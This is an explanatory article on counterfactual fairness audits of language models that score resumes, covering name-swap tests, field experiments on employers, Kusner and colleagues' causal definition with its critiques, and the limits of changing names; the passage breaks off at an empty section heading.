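# Counterfactual Fairness Tests for Language Models That Score Resumes

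## How language models score resumes and how names came to be used as a test

A counterfactual fairness test of a hiring model checks whether the model would have assessed an applicant differently if the applicant's race, gender or another protected trait had been different. Testers can't observe how the same person's life would have gone with a different race, so they usually change only the name on the resume and see whether the result changes. Many cite a formal definition of counterfactual fairness that Kusner and colleagues gave in 2017, but the name test is older and comes from experiments on human employers.

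Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. An LLM evaluator reads a resume and a job description and returns a score, a ranking or a yes/no decision. In a name swap, testers replace the name on a resume and change nothing else. They draw the names from name groups, which are sets of names chosen to signal a race, a gender or both. A name group describes what the names signal, not any real applicant's identity.

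### What the model receives and what it returns

Older machine-learning tools for hiring were trained on past applications that people had rated. An employer can use an LLM without such ratings, by pasting in a job posting, a resume and a few lines of instructions, and get back an assessment that reads like a recruiter's.

The model's opinion often includes a number. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues built a simple pipeline of this kind using real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They gave the model the job requirements, the resume and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. The prompt asked for a prose summary of the candidate's qualifications, ratings from 1 to 5 on experience, professionalism and fit, and a numerical overall recommendation running from "definitely do not hire"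 to "definitely hire". The main analysis used only the overall recommendation. The researchers asked for the rest because models tend to give better answers when they write out an assessment first.

Other set-ups do not use a scale. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it a posting's firm, title, location and date along with one candidate profile, and required a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to offer a phone screen. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, had models compare two resumes at a time. The models could decline to choose in one version but had to pick in the other, as they would in many working systems, where an employer wants a shortlist of fixed length.

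A model can also return only a summary, which a recruiter reads instead of the resume or a second model scores. Because a summary contains no decision, the effects of a name are harder to count. A different name might lead the model to leave out a skill or choose a less favorable adjective, which affects the applicant only if it changes how the recruiter or second model judges the summary.

A score affects an applicant only when the employer uses it to make a decision. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 4 on a five-point scale, an applicant whose score falls from 5 to 4 still gets an interview, but one whose score falls from 4 to 3 does not. If the employer uses a shortlist, the outcome also depends on who else applied, and a very small change in score can determine whether an applicant makes the list when several candidates have similar scores near the last place.

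### How common the practice is

Good figures on employers' use of AI in hiring are scarce. SHRM, the US professional association for human resources (HR), surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% worked in organisations whose HR function had adopted AI, and that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% had AI somewhere in HR. SHRM also surveyed 2,040 HR professionals in February 2025 for its *2025 Talent Trends* series. In that survey, the two most common uses of AI in recruiting were writing job descriptions (66%) and screening resumes (44%).

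If the 44% applies to organisations that use AI in recruiting, as it seems to, the two surveys together suggest that very roughly one organisation in eight uses AI to screen resumes. This is far below the widely circulated figure of about 90% of employers, which Castleman and colleagues repeat with the word "allegedly". But the lower estimate counts organisations rather than applicants, and large employers, which use AI more, also receive more applications. SHRM also asked about AI in general, which includes older resume-parsing software as well as LLMs. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many public agencies and smaller companies use general-purpose models without adapting them to hiring, but they add that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get.

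### Testing employers with invented applicants

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic that the law forbids employers to act on. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and a separate statute protects people aged 40 and over.

Ordinary data make it hard to show that an employer acted on one of these. Two workers who look alike in a labour force survey may look different to an employer, who sees the whole application. Some researchers addressed this by training pairs of actors to apply for the same jobs, but no two actors are exactly alike, they know the study's purpose, and they are expensive. In a correspondence experiment, researchers instead write fictitious applications, assign names to them at random, send them to real employers and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random,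 a difference in average reply rates that is too large to be due to chance must come from the names.

British researchers were using the method by 1970. The best-known American example is a 2004 paper by Bertrand and Mullainathan, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were much more common among White or among Black babies. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that people didn't associate with the expected race. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker resumes, and one of each had a Black-sounding name.

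Half of the 4,870 resumes had White-sounding names, and 9.65% of those received a callback, compared with 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. At these rates, an applicant with a White-sounding name needed to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black-sounding name about 15. The gap was wider for stronger resumes. A stronger resume raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, and the second increase was small enough to be due to chance.

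Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the exercise on a much larger scale and with a different aim. They wanted to know which companies discriminate, so they applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 large firms, with each of a firm's jobs in a different county. They normally sent each job four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name in each pair. In all, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other characteristics the researchers had varied.

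The racial gap varied a good deal between firms, and the worst fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The gender gap varied even more. Men and women heard back equally often overall because some firms favoured men, others favoured women, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

### Why the method suits models

In a field experiment, researchers cannot send an employer the same resume under two names, because the employer will notice. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore sent each employer different resumes, and Kline and colleagues also spaced their pairs a day or two apart to avoid detection. Random assignment makes the averages trustworthy, but researchers cannot observe how a particular employer would have responded to the same resume under another name.

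Bertrand and Mullainathan give a table of callbacks for individual advertisements. White-sounding names got more calls at 8.4% of them, and Black-sounding names at 3.5%. Employers treated the two equally at the remaining 88%, mostly because they called nobody. Some employers in the 3.5% may have preferred Black applicants, but the resumes also differed, so an employer may simply have liked one work history more than another.

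Separate queries to an LLM need not share memory, so a tester can submit an identical resume for the same job under two names or two hundred. The versions of a resume that differ only in the name, paired with one job, form a matched set. The tester can also see the score itself, whereas the field researcher saw only whether an employer called, and can resubmit the same version to measure how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Testing an LLM also takes less work. Kline and colleagues needed a large team and over a year to fill in their applications, while Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs of profiles, each pair identical except for the name, through each of 14 models.

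Their results show that models do not always repeat what employers do, and that a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues had found among large employers. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gaebler and colleagues had likewise found that most of the models they tested, from 2023 and early 2024, rated women and minority candidates moderately higher than men and White candidates.

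Tests on models are less realistic than the field experiments on employers, which recorded how real companies treated applicants they believed were real. Gao and colleagues recorded how models responded to a prompt the researchers had written, and an employer's own prompt, cutoff and pool of applicants could produce a different gap. Gaebler and colleagues therefore conclude that each use of a model needs its own audit.

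### Comparing groups

Most audits summarise their results with a few simple statistics. The selection rate is the share of a group's applications that receive a positive decision, such as a callback or a score at or above the cutoff. Demographic parity holds when selection rates are equal across groups. Writing D = 1 for a positive decision and A for the group, the condition is

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b) for any two groups a and b.

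Exact equality is rare, so auditors also need to measure how far results are from it. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. New York City's audit law for automated hiring tools relies on this ratio. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible adverse impact.

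Suppose an LLM evaluator scores 200 resumes from 1 to 5, once under names from group A and once under names from group B. With a cutoff of 4, 100 resumes pass under the A names and 92 under the B names. The selection rates are 50% and 46%, so the impact ratio for group B is 46/50, or 0.92. The employer then has too many candidates and raises the cutoff to 5. Now 40 resumes pass under the A names and 28 under the B names, so the rates are 20% and 14% and the ratio is 0.70. Raising the cutoff has taken the system from passing the four-fifths rule to failing it, even though the model and its scores are the same.

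This happens with real scores too. Gaebler and colleagues compared the 801 applicants in their Texas data before changing any names. A cutoff of 5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, a cutoff of 4 reversed the order, and a cutoff of 3 selected the groups at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, and they could not show whether the model was biased, because the real applicants in each group had different qualifications. Comparing the same resumes under different names removes those differences.

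The impact ratio has another weakness. It measures the proportional size of a gap but does not test whether the gap is real or what caused it. Callback rates from Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment give a ratio of 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. Those from Kline and colleagues' experiment give 0.92, well above it, even though the gap they measured was far too large for chance to explain and they could name 23 companies as probable discriminators against Black applicants.

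All of these are group-level measures, which compare averages or totals and can hide differences between individual cases. In the Kline study, the average gender gap was about zero because firms that leaned in opposite directions cancelled out. Something similar could happen across resumes within a single model, which could look equal across groups and still treat one applicant differently under another name. Suppose that in the example above exactly 100 resumes had passed under each set of names. The impact ratio would be a perfect 1.0 whether the same 100 resumes had passed both times or a completely different 100.

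## Counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it

Equal selection rates do not protect any particular applicant. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a criterion for individuals, under which a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. The paper is about predictors that insurers, lenders or admissions offices build from past cases, and it predates LLM evaluators.

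Someone born into another group might have attended a different school, lived in a different town and held different jobs. A fairness criterion therefore needs a rule for which of these facts to change along with the group. Kusner and colleagues take their rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

### Causal models and the three steps

A causal model in Pearl's framework has three parts, written (U, V, F). V contains the observable variables, which in a fairness problem are the protected attribute A and the person's other recorded attributes, X. U contains background variables, usually unobservable, that affect the variables in V but are not caused by them. F contains one function for each variable in V, which computes that variable from its direct causes. Arrows drawn from each cause to its effect must not form a loop. All the randomness comes from a probability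 distribution over U, so once the values of U are fixed, the functions determine every variable in V.

An intervention on A replaces the equation that normally sets A with a constant, A = a′, and leaves the other equations unchanged. The change then passes to every variable that A influences, directly or through other variables.

Answering a counterfactual question about a particular person takes three steps:

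1. **Abduction:** work backwards from the facts about the person to their background variables, or to a probability distribution over them if several values are possible.
2. **Action:** intervene to give A its other value.
3. **Prediction:** run the remaining equations again with the person's own background variables.

Suppose a test score X follows the equation X = A + U, where A is 0 or 1. Social advantage adds one point to the score of everyone with A = 1, and U stands for everything else that affects the score. One applicant has A = 1 and a score of 5. Abduction gives U = 4, the action step changes A to 0, and the prediction step gives a score of 4. Under this model, the applicant would have scored one point less as a member of the other group.

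### The definition

Let Y be the outcome that someone wants to predict and Ŷ the prediction. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction that results when an intervention sets A to a. In Definition 5 of the paper, Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of attributes X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A could take.

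Both sides condition on the person's actual attributes, x and a, which serve only as evidence about U. The distribution of predictions for this person in the actual world (left side) must match the distribution for the same person had A been a′ (right side).

In the second world, everything that A causes changes with it, as the test score did above, so X does not stay at x and only the things that do not causally depend on A are held constant. Summaries of Kusner and colleagues' criterion often miss this. For example, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes the question as what would happen if a person's race changed while all other attributes stayed the same.

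This matters in the test score example, where one predictor subtracts the advantage, Ŷ = X − A, and another uses the raw score, Ŷ = X.

| | Actual world (A = 1) | Counterfactual world (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Background variable U | 4 | 4 |
| Test score X | 5 | 4 |
| Prediction from X − A | 4 | 4 |
| Prediction from X | 5 | 4 |

The predictor X − A recovers U, so it is counterfactually fair even though its formula contains the protected attribute. Using X alone leaves A out of the formula but is unfair, because the score includes the advantage. A test that changed A but kept X at 5, as a name swap does, would instead find X − A unfair and X fair.

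Kusner and colleagues motivate the idea with the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it overcharges that group.

In a linear version of the example, X = αA + βU and Y = γU, where A is race, X measures the preference for red cars, U is aggressiveness and Y is the accident rate. An ordinary regression of Y on X alone is unfair because its prediction changes when A changes. A regression on both X and A gives the coefficients γ/β for X and −αγ/β for A. The two effects of A cancel, which leaves the prediction γU, so including race makes the predictor fair.

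That result depends on the causal model. In another of their examples, X is a person's neighbourhood, which depends on race because of segregated housing, and Y is an arrest record, which depends partly on how heavily the police patrol that neighbourhood. X now affects Y directly, and the same regression on X and A is no longer counterfactually fair.

### Building a fair predictor

Lemma 1 of the paper gives the simplest way to satisfy the definition. A descendant of A is any variable that A influences, directly or through other variables. A predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that do not descend from A, because intervening on A leaves them unchanged. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the predictor X − A uses X, a descendant of A, but is still fair because the influence of A cancels out.

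How much a designer can do with the lemma depends on how much they are willing to assume, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Level 1** uses only observed variables that do not descend from A. It needs few assumptions, but race or sex may influence nearly everything on record about a person, so there may be nothing left to use.
- **Level 2** adds unobserved background variables, such as knowledge or talent, that partly determine the observed ones. The designer estimates them from the data and predicts from the estimates.
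- **Level 3** assumes exact equations, for instance that a grade equals a contribution from race and sex plus an error term. The designer subtracts the contribution and predicts from the remainder.

Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's first-year law school average from their college grades (GPA) and their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). They believed that race and sex affected both measures, so neither could be used at Level 1. They compared predictors by root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical prediction error where lower is better.

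| Predictor | What it uses | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Parts of GPA and LSAT that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' error was 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. Kusner and colleagues then assumed the Level 2 model was true, used it to generate data for students with their actual race or sex and with it changed, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex barely affected grades or test scores in the fitted model. This comparison shows how the predictors behave if the Level 2 model is right, but it does not test that assumption.

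### Why averages are not enough

In section 4.3 of their paper, Kusner and colleagues reject a criterion that avoids counterfactuals about individuals by requiring only equal average effects. Under this criterion, giving everyone A = a must produce the same rate of positive predictions as giving everyone A = a′. This would allow strong discrimination against half of the population as long as the other half gained equally.

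An average can also mislead in the opposite direction, as a supplement to the paper explains. Among people with the same score, X = 5, those with A = 1 have U = 4 and get a prediction of 4 from the fair predictor X − A, while those with A = 0 have U = 5 and get a prediction of 5. The average causal effect of A among people with this score is therefore −1, even though changing any one person's A would leave their prediction unchanged. The difference arises from comparing different people, who have the same score but different values of U.

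Definition 5 compares distributions, so opposite effects on different people can still cancel. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, give an example in which a coin flip decides whether a person has charm. The predictor forecasts success for short people with charm and for tall people without it. Changing any person's height would reverse their forecast, but charm is unobserved, so the chance of a favourable forecast is one half at either height and the definition holds.

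Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the two predictions to be equal. They preferred the original partly because a predictor that adds independent random noise in each world would fail the stricter test, and it isn't clear that such noise is unfair. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Plecko and Bareinboim object that the original is not truly a criterion for individuals because it lets the two predictions differ. Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, replies that the two versions differ only in useless cases. That may be true of a predictor designed as a fixed function of U, but it is less clear for an existing system whose inner workings nobody chose.

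### Checking the causal model

The hardest practical problem is that nobody can observe how the same person would have turned out with a different protected attribute, such as race or sex. Kusner and colleagues concede that nobody can fully test the equations of a causal model, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives an example that one can adapt to the test score. Suppose each person has one background value for the world where A = 0 and another for the world where A = 1. Both values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. If ρ = 1, the two values are always equal, which gives the original model X = A + U, and the predictor X − A is fair. If ρ = 0.5, someone whose actual value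 is 1 would on average have had 0.5 in the other world, so their prediction would probably have been different and the predictor is unfair. Researchers can never see both values for one person, so no experiment can reveal ρ.

Kusner and colleagues respond that designers should state their assumptions openly, treat the model as provisional and, where experts disagree, look for predictors that are approximately fair under several models at once. Rho and colleagues instead search for all the causal graphs that fit the data and background knowledge, and report a range for the counterfactual effect rather than a single number. A wide range shows that the data establish little about the effect.

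These difficulties have limited the criterion's use. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, cites a review of 414 credit-scoring articles, none of which applied counterfactual fairness to real credit data. The review attributed this to the difficulty of specifying the causal graph.

Requiring counterfactual fairness can have unwelcome consequences even when the causal model is correct. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) describe a college that sees only an applicant's race and test score, where race influences the score. They prove that to be counterfactually fair, the college must admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score.

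To see why, take the type of applicant with the best chance of admission. Fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance across all the scores the applicant might have had in the other racial group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in the average equals the maximum. If every score is possible in the other group, all its members must have that same best chance. Applying the same argument to one of them shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

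The proof fails if changing race always shifts the score by a fixed amount, as in X = A + U. The college could then admit people with A = 1 who score at least 5 and people with A = 0 who score at least 4. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such fixed shifts to be rare. An employer that sees only resumes is in much the same position as the college.

Kusner and colleagues allow a looser version that treats some effects of the attribute as legitimate. In their example, women apply to more competitive university courses than men, and one might accept the lower admission rate that results. But a looser version can still produce the same lottery, as Nilforoshan and colleagues find in their admissions example even when they forbid only race's influence on the test score through schooling.

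### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is much the same as demographic parity, which needs no causal model. Demographic parity here covers the whole distribution of predictions, not just selection rates. They offer two theorems, one showing that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity and one for the converse.

To argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, Kusner and colleagues first average both sides of Definition 5 over everyone with A = a. The left side becomes the predictions this group actually receives. The right side becomes the predictions its members would have received as members of group a′. If background variables have the same distribution in both groups, those are also the predictions group a′ actually receives, so the two groups' predictions match.

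For the opposite direction, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the background variable U, and predict U. Changing A does not change the prediction, because they have assumed in their causal model that A does not affect U.

Silva objects that calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause of anything. Silva is right that demographic parity does not establish counterfactual fairness. In the example with two background values, the predictor X − A has the same distribution in both groups for every value of ρ, so it always satisfies demographic parity, but it is counterfactually fair only when ρ = 1. Rosenblatt and Witter say that their theorem covers cases where nobody has specified a causal model and one may build one's own. The theorem is true in those cases, but it does not establish how real people would have fared in another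 group.

Silva accepts the other theorem, that counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity, for simple models in which the groups have the same background variables. The 2017 supplement had already noted a version of it. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for an admissions model in which sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables. The implication does not hold in general. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) start from a population in which sex is as good as randomly assigned. They show that counterfactually fair predictors must all satisfy demographic parity only if the people in the dataset still resemble the groups in a randomised trial.

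They doubt that this often holds, because most datasets consist of people who chose to be in them or were chosen by others. In the 1950s, for example, most men at college would probably not have gone if they had been born female, and the women who did get in were not a random sample of women. In the test score example, suppose that people with A = 0 face more obstacles and only those with high U apply. The predictor X − A is still counterfactually fair, but it gives those applicants higher predictions on average, so it violates demographic parity.

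Fawkes and colleagues also raise the case of an applicant with a severe disability who earns the same grades as other applicants. They argue that a standard model would treat this person as an average applicant, although the achievement is exceptional. Silva answers that if disability lowers grades, the applicant would have done even better without it, and a predictor that accounts for both the actual and the counterfactual case will rank them at least as high as an applicant without a disability who has the same grades. This works if the model includes the true effect of the disability, but a model fitted only to people who managed to apply may find hardly any effect and so barely raise the applicant's score.

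Rosenblatt and Witter's title therefore describes much of the applied research better than the definition. Fawkes and colleagues found that almost all published models assume that the groups have the same background variables, and predictors built on that assumption satisfy demographic parity on their own data. If the assumption is false, they may achieve only parity. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add that the group measure that matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the data arose. It can be demographic parity, equal error rates, or equal calibration, where a given score implies the same chance of the outcome in every group.

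Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law school study, picked 40 Black men, and ranked them with the Level 2 and Level 3 predictors. Both predictors count as counterfactually fair under their own assumptions, but the rankings differed greatly. Silva finds this unsurprising because the methods use different information and the data predict grades poorly, but the choice between two untestable models would still have decided which of the men ranked first.

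### How it differs from individual fairness

An older criterion also protects individuals but compares different people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Their condition, known as individual fairness, is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for any two people x and y.

Here M(x) is the probability distribution over outcomes that the system gives person x, D measures the distance between two distributions, and d measures how different the two people are for the task. If two candidates are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of an interview may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

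The condition needs no causal model, but someone has to supply the measure d. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the choice of d is one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose the measure, and that it should be open to public debate.

Whether the two criteria agree depends on the choice of d. If d treats people with the same test score as identical, the raw score X satisfies individual fairness and X − A violates it, which is the opposite of the result under counterfactual fairness. If d compares people by U instead, the criteria agree about both predictors. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that counterfactual fairness becomes indistinguishable from individual fairness if one ignores the causal links between a person's attributes. If d ignores names, a resume and its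 name-swapped copy are at distance zero, so individual fairness requires the system to give both the same distribution of outcomes.

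## What changing a name tests and what it leaves out

If names are irrelevant to a job, a name swap directly tests individual fairness. It is a much poorer test of counterfactual fairness, although people more often describe it that way. Under Definition 5, changing an applicant's race may also change their schools, past employers, address and way of writing, but a name swap leaves everything except the name the same.

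### The direct effect of a name

Split a resume into the name, N, and everything else, R, and write f(N, R) for the score. For an applicant with name n and other contents r, a name swap compares

f(n, r) with f(n′, r),

where n′ comes from another name group. Definition 5 compares

f(N(a), R(a)) with f(N(a′), R(a′)),

where N(a′) and R(a′) are the name and contents that this person's resume would have had if their protected attribute had been a′ instead of a.

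Swapping the name on a resume measures a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of one variable on another while the experimenter holds other routes between them fixed. Only the name changes, but the effect includes any change in how the model scores the rest of the resume. A two-year employment gap might lower the score more under one name than under another, so the size of the effect can differ from resume to resume.

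Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them together. One of these is randomising the names on job applications, which they interpret as an intervention on "race perception", one aspect of race.

The looser version of their criterion, path-dependent counterfactual fairness (Definition 7), fits the name swap better. The designer lists the causal paths from the attribute to the prediction that they consider unfair, and any variable on none of those paths keeps its observed value. If the only listed path runs from race to the name to the score, R stays at r and the comparison becomes a name swap. But a designer who lists only that path accepts every other way race may have shaped the resume.

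### When a failed swap violates the definition

In the test score example, the raw score X passes a swap of the group label but fails Definition 5, and X − A does the reverse. Both cases have counterparts in hiring. An LLM evaluator that ignores names will pass every name swap, but it may still violate Definition 5 if it rewards unpaid internships that members of one group could rarely afford. Another evaluator might treat certain names as a sign that the applicant had fewer opportunities and add points to compensate. It would fail the swap but could come close to satisfying the definition.

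Gaebler and colleagues warn auditors about the first of these cases, using the example of a model that deletes names and pronouns before it scores anyone. A name test would correctly find no effect of the name, but they say this would give only "limited assurances", because race and gender could still influence the score through other details. In their Texas applications, a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender after they removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges. This shows that the remaining text contained information about race and gender, but not that the LLMs used it.

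A failed swap is a violation of Definition 5 if the protected attribute affects nothing on the resume except the name, because R(a′) then equals r and the two comparisons are the same. This assumption is rarely believable if A is an applicant's actual race or gender. But it is true by design if A is the name group that the tester assigned, because the rest of the resume existed before the tester chose the name. In that case, it is fair to say that the evaluator violates counterfactual fairness with respect to the race or gender that the name signals, and that it violates Definition 7 with the name as the only unfair path.

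To support either claim, a test must show a difference between distributions of scores, since two single runs may differ by chance. The test should also cover the range of names the person might have had in the other group, because a single name may not be typical of that group.

Without one of these qualifications, it is more accurate to say that the name directly affects the score. That effect would also violate Definition 5 for an applicant's actual race, unless race's other effects on the resume offset it. To find out whether they do, the tester would need a full causal model, which a name swap does not require.

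### From causal models to edited text

The term "counterfactual fairness" came to cover text edits soon after 2017. Applying Definition 5 to ordinary writing would have required equations for how a person's race or religion affects every word. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) replaced the equations with a list of edits.

They were working on classifiers that estimate whether an online comment is toxic. One such model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Words such as "gay" appeared relatively often in training comments that people had labelled toxic. Garg and colleagues call a classifier f counterfactually fair if

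|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every edited version x′ in Φ(x).

Here Φ(x) is the set of edited versions the designer chooses, and ε is the largest difference the designer will tolerate. If the edits only swap words from a list of identity terms, the condition is called counterfactual token fairness. A token is a word or part of a word that a model processes as one unit.

This definition has no background variables and no abduction step. Garg and colleagues described token fairness as "more limited than general counterfactual fairness". They stressed that they changed words in a text, not anyone's identity, which let them avoid the dispute over whether anyone can intervene on race. They noted that their definition still implies a simple causal model, in which an identity term can change while the rest of the text stays the same.

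That assumption is easier to accept for comments than for resumes. In "Some people are gay", the identity term is part of the comment's subject. A resume describes the life of the person it names, and that person's race may have affected any line of it.

Garg and colleagues tested several ways of training a classifier to meet their condition, using 50 identity terms. They measured the average difference in predicted toxicity between a comment and its edited versions. For non-toxic comments, the difference was 0.140 in the original model. Replacing every listed term with the same placeholder reduced it to zero, and strongly penalising differences during training reduced it to 0.002. For terms left out of training, the original model's difference was 0.091, which the placeholder reduced only to 0.090 and the penalty to 0.076. Similarly, an evaluator trained to ignore one list of names might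 pass a test with those names and still react to others.

They also recognised that some edits should change the result, and they call these pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a toxicity model should not have to score them equally. Resumes can cause a related problem. If a tester puts a man's name on the resume of someone who writes about being a mother, the model may react to the contradiction rather than the gender.

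Gaebler and colleagues avoided such contradictions by changing more than the name. They matched pronouns and titles to the new name and replaced the applicant's college with one chosen at random from three broadly similar Texas universities. They also removed references to husbands, wives, parenthood and ethnic background. These edits make the new identity more believable, but the test no longer changes only the name.

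### Interviews from India and the UK

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between two groups of applicants even though the models were not given their names, and little or no effect when they varied the names within one group. They studied interview transcripts, but changing names can also miss such a gap when models score resumes.

The researchers recorded video interviews with 100 students at an Indian university and 100 job seekers living in the UK or Ireland whose first language was English. Each person answered five general questions typical of a first job interview. They transcribed the recordings with speech recognition software and replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 then rated 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion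 and storytelling.

GPT-4o gave the Indian transcripts significantly lower scores on all four measures, and Gemini did so on all but self-promotion. GPT-4o's median hireability score was 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and 3.25 for the UK ones. After Rao and colleagues adjusted for variety of vocabulary, sentence length, readability, and use of hedging and assertive words, the UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling.

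For the name test, the researchers took 50 of the Indian transcripts and made eight versions of each, using 60 names in all to signal a man or a woman, North or South India, and an upper or lower caste. GPT-4o scored the 400 versions. Region and caste had no significant effect on any measure. Gender had a small effect on hireability (p = 0.031) and positive impression (p = 0.034), but it was not significant in follow-up comparisons, so the researchers doubted it was robust. They concluded that names alone may not be enough to trigger bias.

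This evidence is limited because the researchers replaced Indian names only with other Indian names, so they did not test whether an Indian transcript would have scored higher under a British name. With only fifty transcripts and one model, they could also have missed a small effect.

The gap between the Indian and UK transcripts does not prove bias either. All the Indian participants were aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. Speech recognition can also be less accurate for non-Western accents.

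Even so, an auditor who ran only the name test would have reported no effect of caste or region and missed a half-point gap between the Indian and UK transcripts. Whether that gap violates Definition 5 depends on how the Indian students would have answered if they had grown up in the UK, which nobody can observe.

### What else a name signals

Names carry information about more than race and gender. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on naming from several fields. In Germany, for instance, people associate the name Kevin with a lower social class. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. Names can also reflect a person's generation, and immigrant parents may choose a name partly to help a child fit in. Some Chinese people adopt a Western name for professional use.

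Sociologists such as S. Michael Gaddis have studied which race or ethnicity people perceive from particular names, but a name that strongly signals race may also signal class or nationality. If an evaluator gives lower scores to resumes with distinctively Black names, the cause may be the social class it associates with those names.

Testers can reduce this problem by choosing names that match across groups in typical social background and birth year. They need to do this if they want to find out why the model scores applicants with some names lower. Without matching, the test can still show that the model treats those applicants worse, because an applicant called Lakisha gets the lower score whether the model associates her name with race, class or both.

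The result may also not apply to everyone in the group, because many people's names do not indicate their race. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that compared software's guesses based on names with how people described themselves. The software misclassified 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean. A test that uses only distinctively Black names may therefore provide little information about how the evaluator treats Black applicants with less distinctive names.

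Another objection is that an apparent effect of race may be an effect of how rare a name is. Names used mainly by a minority group are often rarer in the training text, and a model may process a rare name as several tokens but a common one as a single token. Gautam and colleagues list token splitting and frequency among the properties that researchers should measure carefully if they want to study them.

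Testers can match names on both properties, or compare common and rare names from the same name group, which is a kind of placebo edit. If resumes with rare White names lose as many points as those with equally rare Black names, rarity is the more likely explanation. The penalty would still be harmful, because it would fall mostly on groups whose names are rarer.

### Whether race can be a treatment

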